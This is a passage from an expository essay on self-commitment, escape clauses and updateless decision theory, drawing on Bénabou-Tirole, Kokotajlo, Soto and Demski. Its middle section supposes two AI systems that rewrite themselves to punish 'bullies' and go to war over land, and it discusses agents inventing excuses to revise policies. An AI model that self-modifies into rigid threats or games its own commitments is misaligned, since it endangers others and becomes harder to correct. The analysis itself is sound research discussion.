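A town that can't verify emergencies could charge officials for using the clause. If they had to pay 3 units from their department's budget into public funds, they would use the clause to save 30 units but not to save 1. The average cost would then fall to 1.4 without any inspection, not counting the payment, which stays within the town. (Amador and colleagues leave payments like this out of their model.) The charge works only if the department also bears enough of the emergency's harm. A department that bears only 2 of the 30 units would keep the policy rather than pay 3 to save itself 2, and the rest of the town would bear the other 28.

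### Which excuses will a later self accept?

When someone promises herself that she will go running every day, nobody checks that she does or makes her pay if she doesn't. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) explains how such a promise can still hold. People don't know exactly how strong their willpower is, and they forget what past temptations felt like, so they judge themselves by what they did. If she skips a run today, she may conclude that she is weak-willed and that there is no point in trying tomorrow.

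Suppose she is 80% confident that she is strong-willed, and will give up running if her confidence falls below 50%. One day in ten she is ill and ought to rest. If she can later remember whether she was really ill, resting on those days doesn't affect her confidence, because a strong-willed person would have rested too. But skipping a run when healthy would prove that she was weak-willed. Even if she is weak-willed, she may run on healthy days to avoid finding out, so the rule "run every day, except when ill" can work.

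Now suppose she can't tell a real illness from an excuse when she looks back. If the rule worked, resting would say nothing about her willpower, so a weak-willed runner would lose nothing by claiming to be ill every day. But then resting would be evidence of weakness. Her confidence after one rest would be

(0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 29%,

and she would give up. A strong-willed runner who wants to avoid this has to run with a fever. If she had started out 95% confident, one rest would have left her at 66%, and she could have forgiven herself. But a weak-willed runner with the same confidence could then skip every run and still be forgiven.

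Bénabou and Tirole show that without reliable memory the flexible rule is never stable. People lose self-control on ordinary days, or become rigid on days when they should relax, or both. They use this to explain misers and workaholics, who deny themselves things because they fear what giving in would show about them. In one experiment they describe, about a quarter of participants chose a luxury such as a massage over a cash prize worth at least as much, explaining that they would only have spent the cash on things like rent. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether people keep their rules because of their reputation with themselves.

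Excuses therefore survive only if a later self can check them. A diary helps, even if the writer never records the runs she skipped. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, recording a real run takes little effort, while inventing one takes more, and other evidence may expose the invention. People who ran therefore write it down, and a later self can infer from a blank page that she didn't run. Where convincing excuses are too easy to find, "never look for excuses" can be a better rule, because remembering an hour spent searching for an excuse is evidence that there wasn't a good one. The same applies to a town council, whose successors will know its reasons only from the minutes.

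### Binding oneself in ignorance

So far the agent has known what kinds of situation it might face. If its model of the world leaves out something important, a firm rule can do more harm than the abuse it was meant to prevent. Suppose the town thinks that only one period in a hundred is an emergency, and bans exceptions forever because it expects to lose 1.29 units per period by doing so. Then an unforeseen dam upstream makes one period in five an emergency. The town now loses 6.8 units per period under the ban, compared with 5 under an exception that officials always abuse.

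An agent that suspects its model is wrong has good reason to delay binding itself, but delay is dangerous if somebody else might commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. In a game of Chicken, where two drivers drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver wins by visibly throwing her steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

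In Kokotajlo's race to commit first, an agent loses if it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time. It might learn this just by thinking carefully about how the other reasons. So each agent would like to commit before it has thought very much, though all of them would do better if everyone thought for longer.

He imagines two AI systems that each rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely, but with slightly different definitions of bullying. They have to divide 100 units of land, of which the second can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution, one standard of fairness, maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 units each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard, gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 66.7 units for the first and 33.3 for the second. If each has bound itself to the standard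 that suits it better, their demands add up to 116.7 units, so each regards the other as a bully and they go to war.

### How likely is a collision?

Kokotajlo presents his claims tentatively and isn't certain that the problem is big. One objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that a program can bind itself far more firmly than a person can, that others may find its commitments easier to believe, and that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against.

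A simple calculation gives the objection some support. Suppose two agents can each commit now or think first. If both think, they get 5 units each. If only one commits, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both commit, they collide and each loses X. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability 2/(5 + X). If X is 10, each commits 13.3% of the time and they collide in 1.8% of meetings. If X is 100, they collide in fewer than one meeting in two thousand. Agents that understand this game therefore seldom collide. Kokotajlo's worry applies more to agents that commit before they understand the game or who they are playing against.

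This question was still open in 2025 and 2026. One post that links to Kokotajlo's essay, from April 2025, has a title that calls commitment races a technical problem that a superintelligence could easily solve. Another, from April 2026, is the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, whatever its outcome. For example, two agents might agree in advance to replace any war between them with a harmless contest that has the same winner.

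The arrangement must not change how the agents bargain. In the calculation above, reducing the collision loss from 100 to 10 makes both agents bolder and lowers their average result from 4.96 units to 4.73.

### Can an updateless agent change its mind?

An agent that chooses updatelessly sticks to the policy it originally thought best, so it never regrets that policy by its own original standard. This can make it seem unnecessary to plan for exceptions and revisions. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) agrees that updateless choice is exactly what you need if you have some starting beliefs and only want the best expected result according to those beliefs, but doubts that it serves agents well in a complicated world.

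One of his reasons is *trapped priors*, or starting beliefs that an agent can't escape. An updateless policy can respond to evidence, but the agent judges which responses are worthwhile by its starting beliefs. Suppose a firm starts out believing that anyone who offers to negotiate is bluffing, and so adopts a policy of ignoring all such offers. Decades of honest offers won't change the policy, because the firm still judges it by what it believed at the start. Soto's other reason is that updateless agents with different starting beliefs may adopt policies that clash, as in the dispute over land. He reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that superintelligent agents would surely be clever enough to avoid this, but argues that this need not follow. Cleverness helps an agent find the policy that is best according to its own starting beliefs, but the clash comes from the difference between the agents'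 beliefs.

An agent can also be partly updateless. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes a program that thinks briefly, chooses a policy for using whatever it learns later, then thinks for much longer before applying the policy. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is even. The program can't work out the digit in its brief first stage of thinking, so it treats even and odd as equally likely and decides to pay if asked. It still pays after calculating that the digit is even.

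Demski calls this a dirty trick because the theory doesn't specify how long the program should think before choosing. The program will choose foolishly if it chooses too soon, but if it waits too long, it will already know the digit and refuse to pay. In a comment on Demski's post, Soto argues that no general solution exists, because "too soon" and "too late" just mean that the program has learned too little or too much. In another version, the part that chooses the policy also keeps learning, but slowly, so that a policy lasts a long time but not forever.

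Under "open-minded" updatelessness, set out in 2023, an agent has no reason to change its policy when it learns which of the possibilities it had already considered is real. But if it thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to it, it adds this to its original beliefs, perhaps in the way that reverse Bayesianism suggests, and works out which policy would have looked best at the start with that possibility included.

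For example, an agent facing the version with a coin knows from the start that paying is worth $5,050 on average and refusing is worth $100. Seeing heads changes neither figure. Suppose the agent then realizes there might be a second predictor, who gives $20,000 to agents that would refuse. If it thinks this is 50% likely, refusing would have been worth $10,100 on average from the start, so an open-minded agent switches to refusing.

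### Does permission to revise bring the exceptions back?

An agent that has just seen heads would save $100 by refusing to pay, so it has a motive to look for an excuse, and with enough imagination it can usually find one. The exception "unless I think of something new" seems as hard to verify as the runner's illness. If the original predictor expects the agent to invent an excuse 20% of the time, the policy's average value falls from $5,050 to $4,060.

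Open-minded agents partly solve this problem by counting a discovery only if it would have changed their original choice. The $100 loss from paying now never qualifies, because the agent took it into account at the start. An invented possibility counts only if it is quite likely. The second predictor would justify refusing only if the agent thought there was at least a 24.75% chance that the predictor existed. This test rules out most excuses if the agent is honest, but a dishonest agent can exaggerate the probability, and even an honest one may search harder for possibilities that would excuse it from paying.

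Delaying when revisions take effect solves some of the remaining problems. Suppose the flood-plain town lets later councils revise the rule against levees, but only for houses built at least five years after the revision. A council that learns something important about the river can still change the policy. But it can't use the revision to protect existing houses, so nobody will build in the hope that the council will find a reason to revise the rule during the next flood. One proposal for avoiding commitment races also relies on delay. Agents announce commitments that don't bind them yet, and after a fixed period each decides whether to confirm its own after seeing what the others have done.

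Delay doesn't help in a case that will never recur, and it does harm when the discovery is urgent. In these cases, partners can reasonably ask for the same things that make an escape clause work, such as evidence they can check or a payment that would leave a liar worse off. But nobody can fully check that an idea is new to someone, so permission to revise brings back some exceptions. An agent should accept this if it is more likely to have overlooked something important than to deceive itself. A runner deciding at six in the morning whether she has a cold is probably more likely to deceive herself, but most agents planning for the distant future seem more likely to have overlooked something important.

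### Cooperating without inviting exploitation

A broad policy of cooperation can exclude people who exploit it. Unconditional cooperation teaches bullies that threats work, so an agent can instead cooperate only with those who reciprocate, as Gauthier's constrained maximizer does. This condition applies the same test to everyone, strong or weak, and anyone who fails it can pass next time by behaving differently, whereas a party excluded for being powerless can do nothing about it. Kydland and Prescott's argument is also a reason to announce the condition in advance, because people who expect it to apply have less reason to exploit anyone.

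The response can be gradual. Demski suggests that the agents he describes might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a slightly higher probability than they expect from the other player, a strategy he calls NicerBot. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who cooperates with probability p against someone who cooperates with probability q scores 1 + 2q − p on average. Suppose NicerBot always predicts the other player's probability correctly and adds 5 percentage points, up to 100%. Against NicerBot, a player who always defects then scores 1.1 on average, while one who always cooperates scores 2. NicerBot itself scores 0.95 on average against the defector, where an unconditional cooperator would score 0.

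The extra 5 percentage points lead two NicerBots to full cooperation. If they only matched each other, they could get stuck at any rate of cooperation, such as 30%, but each now tries to cooperate slightly more often than the other until both always cooperate. Demski admits that the strategy isn't perfectly stable, because a partner can gain slightly by cooperating only 95% of the time, which scores 2.05.

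A gradual response can also help in the dispute over land, where each side may sincerely believe the other is the exploiter. Suppose the second system demands 50 units, but the first believes the second's fair share is 33.3. Giving in would reward the demand, and going to war would leave both with nothing. Instead, the first system can agree with a probability of 65%. Each system then expects 32.5 units. This is slightly less than the second would get by asking for 33.3, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its claim. The two still fail to agree 35% of the time, so they would do better to settle what counts as fair before either commits to an answer.
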